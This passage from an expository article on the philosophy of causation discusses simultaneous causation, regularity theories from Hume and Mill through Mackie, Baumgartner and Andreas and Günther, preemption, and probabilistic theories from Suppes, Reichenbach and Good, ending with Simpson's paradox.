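The sequential theorist can say that the cushion gives way slightly after the ball presses on it, and that each stage of the pressing causes a slightly later stage of the hollow. But we cannot tell from this delay which is the cause once both are present. Suppose the ball has lain on the cushion for a year. Monday's pressing comes before Tuesday's hollow, but Monday's hollow also comes before Tuesday's pressing. Time order helps only at the start, when the ball lands and the hollow forms. Kant looks at this moment, but he also compares what follows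 when the ball arrives with what follows when a hollow is already there.

### Shepherd's account of causes as combining

The Scottish philosopher Mary Shepherd wrote *An Essay upon the Relation of Cause and Effect* (1824) largely to refute Hume. Landy (2020), in *A Defense of Shepherd's Account of Cause and Effect as Synchronous*, explains that she understood causation as the combination of two objects to form a new one. For example, a spark and a twig combine to produce fire. Both exist before the fire, but they act as causes only when they unite, and the fire exists as soon as they do. Shepherd concluded that cause and effect are simultaneous, and even that they are "different words for the same Essence".

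Many effects seem to come long after their causes. Shepherd's example is nourishment, which she says is the last result of a long series of unions that starts when food meets the stomach and ends when every particle has reached its place in the body. Each union is simultaneous with its own immediate effect.

Shepherd did not answer Hume's argument that a chain of simultaneous causes would collapse into one moment, but Landy constructs an answer for her. Flint and steel combine to make a spark, the spark floats through the air, and then it combines with a twig to make fire. While it floats, the spark changes place but does not combine with anything to make a new object. Time therefore passes between one act of causation and the next, and the chain does not collapse. A follower of Hume would object that the spark's position at one moment causes its position at the next. On Shepherd's view this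 is a mistake, because only objects, not events, are causes and effects.

Gravity acts on a real spark throughout its flight, and Landy accepts that this would be a further combination. He replies that it need not happen, since we can imagine a world that contains only the flint, the steel and the spark they produce. This is enough to answer Hume's claim that simultaneous causes would make succession impossible, but it is less helpful for describing the actual world, where forces act on things all the time.

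A sequential theorist can also say that Shepherd's unions take time. The spark touches the twig, the wood heats up, and then it burns. If "the cause" means the contact, it begins before the fire. If it means the whole process up to the first flame, it is simultaneous with the fire's beginning, but only because we count the start of the fire as part of the cause. Shepherd also needs time order. If cause and effect are the same union under two names, the spark and twig seem to count as the causes because they existed before the union, while the fire did not.

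### Russell's dilemma

Hume could place an effect at the next moment after its cause because he thought that time consists of indivisible moments. Russell (1912) assumed instead that time is dense, meaning that there is always another instant between any two. He criticized a dictionary definition on which the cause must end before its effect begins, with no gap between them.

Clay, in *Russell and the Temporal Contiguity of Causes and Effects*, reconstructs the argument against temporal contiguity. If time is dense, no two instants are adjacent, so a cause and an effect that each last only an instant cannot be adjacent either. If the cause instead lasts for a minute, it either changes during that minute or does not.

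If a cause changes while it lasts, only its later part adjoins the effect. Someone could alter the first thirty seconds of a one-minute cause without altering the effect, provided the last thirty stayed the same, so the first thirty are not part of the true cause. The same argument rules out the next fifteen seconds, then the next seven and a half, and so on, never reaching the true cause. Russell objects that unchanging causes do not exist in nature. He also finds it too strange that one should exist "placidly" for a while and then "suddenly explode into the effect", when it could just as well have done so sooner. He concludes that if there are causes and effects at all, there must be a gap in time between them.

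If time passes between a cause and its effect, something can intervene to prevent the effect. For example, someone puts a penny in a ticket machine, but an earthquake wrecks the machine before the ticket comes out. To guarantee the ticket, we would have to count everything in the surroundings as part of the cause, and then the same cause would almost never occur twice. Constant conjunction would then mean very little. Russell accepted the time gap and gave up the idea that causes guarantee their effects.

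The sequential theorist has several replies. One is to agree with Hume that time is not dense. Clay notes that classical mechanics and relativity treat time as continuous, and therefore dense, although some newer theories, such as loop quantum gravity, do not.

Another reply accepts dense time and looks more carefully at where causes stop and effects start. Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum had argued that a cause must either be simultaneous with its effect or leave a gap before it. Hansson Wahlberg (2017) answers them in *Meso-level Objects, Powers, and Simultaneous Causation* by showing that there is another possibility. Suppose the cause lasts from noon up to and including 12:01, and the effect exists at every instant after 12:01 but not at 12:01 itself. Then no instant belongs to both or lies between them, and the effect has no first instant. Clay objects that no observation could show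 whether 12:01 belongs to the cause or to the effect, and he points out that this reply does not prevent Russell from shortening the cause.

Clay points out that the shrinking argument works only for causes that change continuously. A cause that changes in a few separate steps has a last change, which Russell cannot divide further. But many causes, such as the swing of a bat, seem to change continuously. For these, the sequential theorist can stop looking for a final part that produces the effect by itself. The first thirty seconds affect the outcome by affecting the last thirty, and there are always further causes in between. Hansson Wahlberg mentions this option too. Its drawback is that no cause is ever next to its effect, so contiguity can mean only that the process has no breaks. Hume expected more, since he thought that distant causes and effects are joined by links that adjoin one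 another.

### Forces and accelerations

Huemer and Kovitz (2003), in *Causation as Simultaneous and Continuous*, agree with Russell that dense time is a problem for the sequential view, but they conclude instead that a cause and its direct effect must be simultaneous. They assume, as Hume did, that nothing acts directly at a time when it does not exist. If time is continuous and a cause comes before its direct effect, at least part of the cause would have to act across a stretch of time in which that part no longer exists.

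Sequential theorists can easily answer the everyday examples of simultaneous causation. When an engine pulls a wagon, the coupling stretches a little before the wagon moves, although the two seem to move together. The electrons in a hot iron bar absorb energy before they radiate it, although the bar seems to glow as soon as it is hot. A push on one end of a pencil also takes time to move the other end, even though the effect seems instant, because according to the theory of relativity no influence travels faster than light.

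Huemer and Kovitz give a better example, Newton's second law, F = ma, where F is the force on a body, m its mass and a its acceleration. Suppose someone pushes a 2-kilogram ball with a steady force of 10 newtons for half a second. The ball accelerates at 5 metres per second per second throughout the push, and the law contains no delay between force and acceleration. The Lorentz law, which gives the force on a charged body from the electric and magnetic fields around it, has no delay either. The speed of light adds none, because the law uses the fields at the body's own location.

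They also answer Hume's collapse argument. They accept it for a series of separate events, each simultaneous with the next, but deny that a continuous process is such a series. A force exerted over an interval causes a change of velocity over the same interval. As the ball's velocity changes, so does its position, and as bodies change position, the forces between them change. The forces, velocities and positions all change together, and the process still takes time.

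Robin Le Poidevin objected in 1991 that simultaneous causation would violate the conservation of momentum. When one billiard ball sets another moving, the cause is the first ball's momentum before the collision and the effect is the second ball's momentum after it. If both existed at once, there would be too much momentum. Hansson Wahlberg raises a similar objection against Mumford and Anjum, who describe momentum as a power that one ball passes to the other. Huemer and Kovitz reply that a collision takes a short time, during which one ball loses momentum exactly as fast as the other gains it. The cause and direct effect are these two rates of change, which can be simultaneous without breaking any law. The second ball's final momentum is an indirect effect, which comes later.

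The sequential theorist can reply that the effect is the ball's final speed, and that the acceleration is a description of how the speed was changing, not a separate event. When the push ends, the 2-kilogram ball is moving 2.5 metres per second faster than before, and it reached that speed only after most of the push was over. Newton's law is equally true on both descriptions, so it cannot show which is correct. The argument from continuous time does not settle the matter either, because it is about direct causes, and someone who thinks there are always further causes between a cause and its effect will deny that direct causes exist.

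If forces and accelerations are simultaneous, we cannot use their timing to tell which are the causes. Huemer and Kovitz appeal instead to the fact that the arrangement of bodies fixes their accelerations, while many different arrangements fit the same acceleration. Hume could allow for simultaneous causes by requiring only that a cause never begins after its effect. That weaker condition fits the stove, the cushion and the force on the ball. But when two things begin together, neither this condition nor the rest of his definition determines which is the cause.

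## Regularities that are not causal, and the repairs to the theory

Simultaneous causes are a problem for Hume's condition of temporal priority. In most other objections, critics grant that causes precede their effects and dispute the condition of constant conjunction instead. Some regular sequences are not causal, so Hume's conditions are not sufficient for causation. There also seem to be causes that belong to no regular sequence, which suggests that his conditions are not necessary either.

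### Patterns without causes, and causes without patterns

Kistler's *Metaphysics of Causation* recounts Thomas Reid's 1788 objection that on Hume's theory night must cause day and day must cause night, because each has always followed the other with no gap between them. Kistler adds that sunset and sunrise make a clearer example, because a night is rather long for an event. Hume can't answer by appealing to temporal priority, since every sunset does come before the next sunrise.

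The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses another case, adapted from Bertrand Russell. At five o'clock the factory hooters sound in Manchester, and a moment later workers in London, who cannot hear them, go home. This happens every working day, but the hooters don't cause the Londoners to leave. Both events have a common cause, the end of the working day at five. A barometer that falls before a storm is a similar case.

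Hume could have used contiguity to rule out the Manchester hooter as a cause of the London workers' leaving, since nothing passes from Manchester to London. But he later dropped that condition, and it would not help much if the two factories stood side by side and each group of workers listened only for its own hooter. Temporal priority makes the problem worse, because it makes the earlier of two effects look like the cause of the later one.

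The extinction of the dinosaurs, plausibly caused by a giant meteor, raises the opposite problem. Constant conjunction requires that events like the impact are always followed by events like the extinction, but the next giant meteor will not kill off the dinosaurs, because they are already extinct. Describing the cause so that only this impact fits would make the regularity hold trivially, but if trivial regularities are enough for causation, absurd causes qualify too. In *Causation*, Fenton-Glynn imagines an isotope of which only one atom ever exists, and that atom decays right next to Lincoln just before he gives the Gettysburg Address. Every decay of that isotope is followed by a famous speech, but the decay did not cause the speech.

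A regularity theorist has a fairly good answer about the dinosaurs. The impact led to the extinction through smaller steps that follow patterns that do repeat. Dust blocks sunlight, plants die without light, and animals die without food.

This answer will not satisfy philosophers who believe in singular causation, the view that whether one event causes another depends only on those two events and what lies between them. For them, meteors elsewhere in the universe have no bearing on what this one did. C. J. Ducasse argued in 1926 that the cause of an event is the only change in its immediate surroundings immediately before it. If the only such change before a window broke was a brick striking it, then the strike was the cause, whatever other bricks do. On this view, regularities are generalisations about causes that we can already identify one at a time.

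Ducasse gave up constant conjunction but kept contiguity and temporal priority, so his theory depends on those two conditions even more than Hume's does. As a result, it includes too much in the cause when two changes happen together. If a canary sings as a brick hits a window, his theory makes the sound waves reaching the glass part of the cause of its breaking. The obvious reason for leaving the song out is that canaries often sing near windows without breaking them, but that is a fact about other cases, which his definition of a cause doesn't take into account.

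In a 1971 lecture, Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an effect comes out of its cause, as a child comes from its parents, and that no claim about what always happens captures this. People may know that they caught a disease from someone without believing that everyone exposed to it falls ill. Her example shows that we can know a cause without knowing a strict regularity, but there may still be one, because those who fall ill may differ from the others in some unidentified way. Hume could add, as he said about experiments, that a person with wide experience of other causes can often identify a cause from one case.

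### Mill's complete causes and the laws of nature

In *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (first published in 1843), John Stuart Mill had already used unnoticed differences to explain exceptions. In one of his examples, a person eats a certain dish and dies. Others may eat it and live, but death may always follow when the person eating it also has, say, a severe allergy to something in it. For Mill, the real cause is "the sum total of the conditions, positive and negative taken together". The allergy is a positive condition, and the absence of an antidote is a negative one.

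People usually call only one of these conditions the cause. Mill noticed that they often choose the one that came last, here the eating, not the allergy. But he thought the choice was capricious and depended on the purpose of the conversation. We say that an army was surprised because the sentinel was away from his post, although his absence did not create the enemy. Fenton-Glynn develops an example from the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in which a factory keeps oxygen out of a process that produces sparks. If oxygen leaks in and a spark later starts a fire, we blame the oxygen, even though the spark came last. Hart and Honoré thought people pick out whatever was abnormal.

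Mill summed up all the negative conditions as the absence of counteracting causes. This is convenient, but it puts the word "cause" back into the definition of a cause.

To answer Reid, Mill required that the succession be unconditional as well as invariable. Day follows night only if the sun rises. If the sun never rose again, the night would go on, so night is not the cause of day. This is the right result, but it relies on a claim about circumstances that have never occurred, which a list of what has happened does not settle. Mill therefore needed to distinguish laws of nature from patterns that merely happen to hold.

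Frank Ramsey and David Lewis developed his answer into the best-system account of laws. Someone who knew every fact about the history of the world could organise those facts into different deductive systems, each with axioms from which the rest follow. A system with one short axiom would be simple but uninformative, while a list of every fact would be fully informative but not simple. The laws are the generalisations that belong to the system with the best balance of simplicity and strength, or to all the best systems if several tie. They are still only regularities. Cocks crow before every sunrise, but a system that already covers the Earth's rotation would gain very little from an axiom about cocks.

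The world alone may not determine which system is best. How much simplicity to give up for extra strength may depend on what people find useful. A system may also look simple in one vocabulary and complicated in another. Lewis dealt with the vocabulary problem by assuming that some properties are natural, meaning that they mark real similarities between things, but he did not analyse naturalness further.

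A more serious problem is that a law need not be causal. A pendulum 100 centimetres long takes about two seconds to swing out and back, and the law connecting length and period lets us calculate either from the other. Nobody thinks that the period causes the length. The requirement that causes precede their effects seems to exclude this case, since the pendulum has its length and period at the same time. But Kistler points out that such laws also produce regular successions in any system that stays the same. If nobody adjusts the pendulum, its period on Monday is followed by its length on Tuesday.

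Appealing to laws doesn't fully solve the problem of night and day either. Fenton-Glynn notes that causal claims such as "aspirin relieves pain" also need support from laws, although the claims themselves are not laws of fundamental physics. Presumably they follow from the fundamental laws together with facts about human bodies. But the succession of day and night also follows from fundamental laws, together with facts about the Earth's rotation. Anyone who accepts the aspirin regularity on this basis needs a further reason to reject the succession of day and night.

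### Mackie's house fire

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, writing in 1965 and 1974, kept Mill's sets of conditions but allowed a single member of a set to be a cause. In his example, a house has caught fire and experts blame a short circuit. They know that short circuits don't always start fires and that fires can start in other ways. Greatly simplified, the regularity behind their judgement is that the house burns if and only if one of these sets of conditions holds:

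- there is a short circuit, flammable material lies nearby, and there is no sprinkler;
- an arsonist is at work with petrol;
- a burning tree falls on the house.

The short circuit is an INUS condition, Mackie's term for an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. It is insufficient because a short circuit alone does not burn down a house. It is non-redundant because flammable material in a house without sprinklers does not catch fire by itself. The set of conditions it belongs to is unnecessary because an arsonist could have done the same damage, but sufficient because a fire always follows when all of them are present. On Mackie's theory, the short circuit caused this fire if it is an INUS condition of such fires and the rest of its set was present.

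Oxygen is missing from the list because Mackie judged causes against a "causal field", the background that investigators take for granted. For example, being born is necessary for dying, but a coroner takes it for granted and does not list it as a cause of death.

This explains how a cause can lack a constant conjunction with its effect, and how investigators who have ruled out the arsonist and the tree can infer that there was a short circuit. But the same inference reveals a weakness in the theory. A fire, with no arsonist and no falling tree, is sufficient for a short circuit to have occurred, so the fire is an INUS condition of the short circuit. Fenton-Glynn observes that effects are often INUS conditions of their causes. Hume could exclude the fire as a cause because it came later. Mackie did not want to rule out backward causation by definition, so he looked for another account of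 causal priority, but the one he found did not satisfy him.

### How the hooters become a cause

Mackie saw that his theory also let in the Manchester hooters. Two regularities are enough to show this. The Manchester hooters sound if and only if either it is five o'clock and they are in working order, or there is a fire drill in Manchester. The Londoners stop work if and only if either it is five o'clock and the London signals are working, or there is a fire drill in London. The argument then runs as follows:

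1. Suppose that the Manchester hooters sound and there is no drill in Manchester. Then it must be five o'clock.
2. Suppose also that the London signals are working. Since it is five o'clock, the Londoners stop work.
3. So the hooters, the absence of a Manchester drill and the working London signals are together sufficient for the Londoners to stop work.
4. None of the three is redundant. If we leave out the hooters, the other two conditions can hold at three o'clock, when everyone is still working. If we leave out the absence of a drill, the hooters may be sounding at three because of one. If we leave out the London signals, it is five o'clock but nothing tells the Londoners to go.
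5. The set is not necessary, because a drill in London would also stop work there.
6. The hooters are therefore an INUS condition of the Londoners' stopping work. On an ordinary day all three conditions hold, so on Mackie's theory the hooters are a cause.

The argument goes backwards from the hooters to the hour, then forwards from the hour to the Londoners leaving. Mackie's regularities allow both steps. Requiring causes to precede their effects would not block the argument, since the hooters sound a moment before the Londoners leave.

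In 1973, Lewis stated the regularity theory more exactly in order to reject it. *A Regularity Theory of Causation* (Andreas and Günther, 2024) summarises his version. One event causes another if both occur and the second follows logically from the first together with some laws and particular facts, but not from those laws and facts alone. The laws must also be needed for the inference.

Lewis argued that three kinds of event wrongly meet these conditions. An effect may look like a cause of its own cause, as if the fire had caused the short circuit. Two effects of a common cause may look like cause and effect, as with the hooters. And an event may look like a cause although another event produced the effect first, which philosophers call preemption. Lewis saw little hope of repairing the theory and proposed analysing causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause. Regularity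 theories then lost most of their support.

### Removing redundant conditions

In 2001, Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May found a way to exclude the hooters. Mackie had removed redundant conditions from each set, but Graßhoff and May also removed redundant sets from the list.

Suppose that all the signals always work. Each of these three conditions is then sufficient for the Londoners to stop work: it is five o'clock, there is a drill in London, or the Manchester hooters sound without a drill in Manchester. The table lists four kinds of occasion.

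| Occasion | Manchester hooters | Londoners stop work | Sufficient conditions that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five o'clock, no drills | Sound | Yes | Five o'clock; hooters without a Manchester drill |
| Three o'clock, drill in London | Silent | Yes | London drill |
| Three o'clock, drill in Manchester | Sound | No | None |
| Five o'clock, drill in Manchester | Sound | Yes | Five o'clock |

The Londoners stop work only when it is five o'clock or there is a drill in London, so the third condition, that the Manchester hooters sound without a drill there, is redundant. We cannot drop five o'clock instead. When a Manchester drill falls at five and there is no London drill, the Londoners still stop work, but the hooters condition fails because Manchester is having a drill. Only five o'clock and the London drill remain as causes.

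This solution works only if the Manchester hooters have another cause, such as the drills. If the hooters sounded at five o'clock and at no other time, "the hooters sound" and "it is five o'clock" would be true on exactly the same occasions, and we could put either on the list and drop the other. A strict regularity theorist, who considers only what actually happens, also needs at least one drill to fall at five o'clock. Otherwise "the hooters sound and there is no drill" would still be true exactly when it is five o'clock.

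Alternative causes also give regularity theorists a way to tell cause from effect without using time. Five o'clock is sufficient for the hooters to sound, and so is a drill, but the sound is not sufficient for either one. If the sound had only one possible cause, each would be sufficient for the other, and this method could not distinguish cause from effect.

Michael Baumgartner developed this theory further in 2013. Whether a condition is redundant depends on which factors we consider, so an investigator who overlooks a factor may keep a redundant condition. Baumgartner therefore required that a cause remain not redundant however many factors we add, as long as the new factors are not connected to the old ones by logic or definition.

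### Two throwers and one bottle

Pruning does not solve the problem of preemption. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's rock flies through the space where the bottle was. Only Suzy's throw breaks the bottle, but Billy's throw also satisfies the regularity and temporal priority conditions, since a bottle breaks whenever he throws at one and he throws before this one breaks. Contiguity would exclude Billy's throw, since his rock never touches the bottle, but Mackie's and Lewis's versions of the regularity theory do not require contiguity.

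Three regularities describe the case:

- Suzy's rock hits the bottle if and only if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits the bottle if and only if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit it.
- The bottle breaks if and only if Suzy's rock or Billy's rock hits it.

None of these contains a redundant condition. Even so, Andreas and Günther show that in cases with this structure the preempted event still meets Lewis's conditions. Suppose Billy throws. If Suzy throws too, her rock breaks the bottle, and if she doesn't, Billy's does. The bottle breaks either way, so its breaking follows from Billy's throw and the laws. This reasoning is valid, but in one of its two cases Billy's rock hits the bottle, which never happened.

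Baumgartner avoids this result by requiring an active path from cause to effect. Every step on the path must have occurred, along with whatever other conditions it needed. Suzy's throw has an active path to the breaking, through her rock hitting the bottle, but Billy's throw has none. This requirement plays much the same role as Hume's contiguity, but it connects cause and effect by linked regularities instead of by things that touch.

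Preemption is also hard for the simplest counterfactual theory, on which Suzy's throw is a cause only if the bottle would not have broken without it. Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. Lewis also counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of events links them, each depending on the one before. This handles the case in which Billy puts down his rock when he sees Suzy throw, because once her rock is in the air, the breaking depends on its flight, and its flight depends on her throw. The chain is missing when both throw, since Billy's rock would break the bottle even if Suzy's vanished on the way.

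On some later counterfactual theories, Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle would have survived if she had not thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit it. Andreas and Günther note that counterfactual theories have only recently handled the range of cases that Baumgartner's theory does. Preemption is therefore no longer a good reason to prefer counterfactual theories.

### Current theories and an unsolved dilemma

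A gap in the pruning method came to light in 2023, when Baumgartner and Falk, in *Boolean Difference-Making*, showed that effects could still pass for causes of their own causes. They describe a city that gets its electricity from a nuclear plant and a wind farm. Two regularities hold because of how the system works:

- **Power:** the city has power if and only if the nuclear plant is operational, or the wind farm is operational and there is wind.
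- **Alarm:** an alarm sounds if and only if the nuclear plant or the wind farm is not operational.

Together they imply another regularity: the nuclear plant is operational if and only if either the alarm is silent or the city has power while the wind farm is not operational. No condition here is redundant, so on all earlier regularity theories the alarm's silence would help cause the plant to be operational.

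Baumgartner and Falk solve this by pruning whole regularities as well as conditions. The regularity about the plant follows from the power and alarm regularities, so it can be removed. Neither the power regularity nor the alarm regularity follows from the other two, so both have to stay. About 35% of the causal structures that Baumgartner and Falk generated at random by computer produced misleading regularities of this kind.

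Baumgartner and Falk's theory assumes what they call causal uniqueness, that a complete set of facts always fits exactly one causal structure. This implies that no effect has only one cause, since a one-to-one pairing would leave the direction of causation open. They take it for granted that our world is like this, and say their theory does not apply to any world that isn't. Andreas and Günther agree that alternative causes seem always to exist in fact, but they want a theory that covers every conceivable case, including an event with only one possible cause.

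The purpose of the theory determines which of these aims is reasonable. Baumgartner and Falk want a foundation for methods, used mainly in the social sciences, that search data for necessary and sufficient conditions. For that purpose the theory only has to be true of the actual world, but someone who wants to know what causation is in general needs more than that. Believers in singular causation will find this theory even less acceptable than Hume's, because it makes each causal fact depend on a whole pattern of facts rather than on one regularity.

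According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreas and Günther raised a more damaging objection in a separate 2024 article and admitted that it also applied to their own regularity theory. They argued that such a theory can either reduce causation to regularities or apply to the standard cases, but not both.

Suppose we describe the bottle case by mentioning only the two throws and the breaking. The bottle then breaks if and only if Suzy or Billy throws. Since both throw, Billy's throw looks as much like a cause as Suzy's. To get the right answer, we have to include whether each rock hits, so Baumgartner assumes that the description of a case is complete. But once we include the hits, Suzy's rock hits if and only if she throws. Her throw is the only possible cause of the hit in this description, and the regularity does not determine which of the two causes the other. If we add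 another possible cause of the hit, the description was not complete. If we stipulate that the throw causes the hit, we have put causation into the description and no longer reduce causation to regularities.

In *A Regularity Theory of Causation*, Andreas and Günther mention that where a regularity has no direction of its own, one could follow Hume and take the earlier event as the cause. Suzy throws her rock before it hits, so the throw is the cause, and identifying it as such requires no causal assumptions. However, this approach would exclude simultaneous and backward causation.

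Even then, time order does not always determine the causal structure. Suppose that Billy stays at home, and that Suzy's throw, the hit and the breaking always occur together, in that order. These facts fit both a chain, in which the throw causes the hit and the hit causes the breaking, and a fork, in which the throw causes the hit and, separately, the breaking. Baumgartner and Falk point out that every deterministic chain has a matching fork. They would look for further factors to tell the two apart, such as a catapult that can make the rock hit without anyone throwing it. But if the description was already complete, there are no further factors to find.

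Andreas and Günther suggest treating the simple description as an abridged version of a richer one, in which every effect has several possible causes. This is promising, since a rock can hit a bottle in many ways. But a reductive theory would have to explain, without mentioning causes, which details we may leave out, and they have left that for later work. The Encyclopedia's revision of January 2026 reports no solution to the dilemma.

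## Raising the probability of an effect

Hume and later regularity theorists all require some set of conditions that the effect always follows. Smoking causes lung cancer, yet most smokers never get it. Mill would say that the smokers who get it differ from the others in some hidden respect, perhaps a genetic susceptibility. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, perhaps nothing determines in advance which smokers fall ill. In that case no set of conditions is sufficient for cancer, and a regularity theorist has to conclude that nothing caused it.

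Nobody has found a set of conditions that is always followed by lung cancer, but researchers believe that smoking causes the disease because smokers get it far more often than non-smokers do. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if causes had to guarantee their effects, we could not be sure that smoking causes cancer until somebody had shown that such a guarantee exists.

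Germund Hesslow argued that scientists who use statistics to find causes take determinism for granted. In his example, Jones has a universally fatal disease, takes a new medicine and recovers. We conclude that the medicine cured him, because nothing else could have. Patrick Suppes replied in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality* (1984) that hardly any disease is universally fatal. We could also conclude that the medicine cured Jones if we thought that most recoveries have an identifiable cause and the rest are spontaneous.

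Suppes defended a probabilistic theory of causation, in which a cause raises the probability of its effect but doesn't have to guarantee it. The theory also excludes some regularities that Hume's definition counts as causal, such as the one between eating carrots and eventual death.

### Why probability-raising has no direction

C raises the probability of E if P(E | C) > P(E | not C). This is equivalent to P(E | C) > P(E), because P(E) is a weighted average of the probabilities with and without C. Suppes illustrates the idea with figures on cholera from 1915. Of 279 inoculated people, 276 (98.9%) escaped the disease. Of 539 people who had not been inoculated, 473 (87.8%) escaped it.

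Probability-raising is a kind of correlation, so it works in both directions. If P(E | C) > P(E), then multiplying both sides by P(C) gives

P(C and E) > P(C) × P(E),

and dividing both sides by P(E) gives P(C | E) > P(C). In the cholera figures, 37% of the people who escaped had been inoculated, but only 4% of those who fell ill. Escaping cholera therefore raises the probability of having been inoculated, although it obviously did not cause anyone's inoculation.

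### Two uses of time order

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in *The Direction of Time* (1956), and Suppes, in a 1970 book, independently arrived at equivalent definitions of a cause. Both relied on what Reichenbach called screening off. C screens off A from B if, once we know that C occurred, A tells us nothing more about B:

P(B | A and C) = P(B | C).

Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, quotes Reichenbach's definition, on which an event is causally relevant to a *later* event if no set of events "earlier than or simultaneous with" the first screens it off from the second. Suppes proceeds in three steps:

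- C is a **prima facie cause** of E if C occurs before E and P(E | C) > P(E).
- C is a **spurious cause** of E if it is a prima facie cause, but there is a set of still earlier alternatives, exactly one of which must occur, such that C makes no difference to the probability of E once we know which of them did.
- C is a **genuine cause** of E if it is a prima facie cause and not a spurious one.

Time order distinguishes the cause from the effect, as it did for Hume, and limits which events can show that a correlation is spurious. This limit matters because an intermediate cause can screen off a cause from its effect, just as a common cause can screen off its effects from each other. Unprotected sex causes AIDS only through HIV infection, so among people who have HIV, how they caught it makes no difference to their chance of developing AIDS. If events after the supposed cause could show that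 a correlation is spurious, unprotected sex would be classed as a spurious cause of AIDS, as would nearly every cause that works through intermediate steps.

Suppes took time order for granted. According to Salmon's *Probabilistic Causality*, Reichenbach instead hoped eventually to derive the direction of time from causal relations.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, had published a related theory in 1961 and 1962. He too required causes to come first, but he wanted to measure how strongly one event tends to cause another. In outline, he took the state of the universe just before C, written U, and compared the chance that E fails to happen without C and with it:

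tendency of C to cause E = log [ P(not E | not C, U) / P(not E | C, U) ].

The measure is positive if C makes E more likely and zero if C makes no difference. In *Actual Causation*, De Craecker applies it to an urn with a red ball on one side and a black ball on the other. Each shake of the urn has a one-in-four chance of swapping them, and the player wins if the red ball is on the left after four shakes. A red ball that starts on the left ends there with probability 17/32, so the tendency of starting on the left to cause a win is log (17/15), or about 0.13. With only one shake, it would be log 3, or about 1.1.

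These definitions were designed for causes with exceptions, and they work badly when the causes are themselves fully determined, as in the perfect regularities that Hume started from. Suppose the second domino in a row falls if and only if the first one does. Once we know that the first domino fell, knowing that the second fell doesn't change the probability that the third did. The first fall came earlier, so on Suppes's definition the second domino's fall is a spurious cause of the third's. Reichenbach noticed that probabilities of one make screening off trivial, and he excluded them when he defined what it is for one event to lie causally between two others, but not when he defined causal relevance. Good's measure has a similar problem, because if U makes C certain, the probability of anything given U without C is undefined.

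### The barometer

The falling barometer, like the Manchester hooters, comes before an event that it does not cause. Suppose that pressure drops on 20% of days. The barometer falls with probability 0.9 after a drop and 0.1 otherwise, and a storm follows with probability 0.8 after a drop and 0.05 otherwise. Over 1,000 days we should expect roughly these numbers of storms:

| | Barometer falls | Barometer does not fall |
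|---|---|---|
| Pressure drops | 144 storms in 180 days (80%) | 16 storms in 20 days (80%) |
| Pressure does not drop | 4 storms in 80 days (5%) | 36 storms in 720 days (5%) |
| All days | 148 storms in 260 days (57%) | 52 storms in 740 days (7%) |

In the bottom row, a storm is about eight times as likely when the barometer falls, but the difference disappears in each of the rows above, where we know how the pressure changed. The barometer's fall is a spurious cause because the change in pressure came before it and screens it off from the storm. On Good's measure, the fall's tendency to cause a storm is log 1, or zero, because the state of the universe just before the fall includes the pressure.

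This works only if we describe the pressure in enough detail. Drops can be large or small, and someone who knows only that the pressure dropped can still learn from the barometer how far it fell. The barometer would then remain correlated with storms even among days when the pressure dropped.

### Three general principles

Reichenbach generalised from cases like this one. Under his **common cause principle**, if A and B are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause C that meets these conditions:

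1. A and B are independent given C.
2. A and B are independent given not C.
3. C raises the probability of A and also that of B.

Together these conditions imply that A and B are correlated, which is why Reichenbach thought a common cause explains the correlation. If many students in a dormitory fall ill on the same night, for example, we suspect that a dinner they shared made them ill.

However, an event can meet the conditions without being a common cause. Salmon describes Ellis Crasnow's example of a man called Brown, who usually takes the 8.30 bus to work. On some days he takes the 7.30 bus, and on exactly those days he finds coffee ready and a visitor waiting. The early bus ride screens off the coffee from the visitor and comes before he finds either, but it causes neither. The common cause is an appointment that his secretary made by telephone the day before.

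The **causal Markov condition** extends Reichenbach's idea to whole causal graphs. Under this condition, each variable is independent of all others except its direct and indirect effects, given the values of its direct causes. In the barometer case, we can then find the probability of any combination of values by multiplying together the probability of each variable's value given its direct causes. A day with a pressure drop, a falling barometer and a storm has probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144, which gives the 144 days in the table.

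We should not expect the condition to hold if the graph omits a common cause. Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma proved that it holds if each variable depends deterministically on its direct causes plus an error term, and the error terms are independent of one another. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines instead defend it as an empirical assumption that researchers already rely on. For example, when a drug trial assigns treatment at random and the treated patients recover more often, researchers conclude that the drug works. That conclusion would not follow if correlations could arise without any causal link.

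Reasoning in the other direction, from independence to the absence of a causal link, requires assuming **faithfulness**, which means that the only independencies among the variables are those implied by the Markov condition. Two causal influences that exactly cancelled each other would violate this assumption.

### Causes that lower the probability of their effects

Probability-raising also seems to exclude some genuine causes. Deborah Rosen imagined a golfer whose shot hits a branch and bounces into the hole. Hitting a branch makes a good score less likely, but this shot would not have gone in without it. Suppes replied that the probability may go up once we include the exact angle of the bounce. Salmon thought this reply ad hoc and gave an example from the dice game craps. A player who throws a 4 on the first toss has a one-in-three chance of winning, down from nearly a half, but may still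 win by throwing another 4 before a 7. In that case, the first 4 is a step towards the win. Both examples concern token events. They are weaker objections to a theory about types of events, since nobody thinks that hitting branches generally causes good golf scores.

A more serious problem arises for types as well. Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, supposes that smoking causes heart disease, that exercise prevents it more effectively, and that smokers exercise more than other people. These invented figures show what can happen:

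| | Smokers with heart disease | Non-smokers with heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 90 of 900 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Do not exercise | 40 of 100 (40%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Everyone | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 275 of 1,000 (27.5%) |

Suppose smoking raises the risk of heart disease both among people who exercise and among people who do not, yet smokers as a whole have less heart disease than nonsmokers. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. On Suppes's definition, smoking would not even be a prima facie cause of heart disease in this case.

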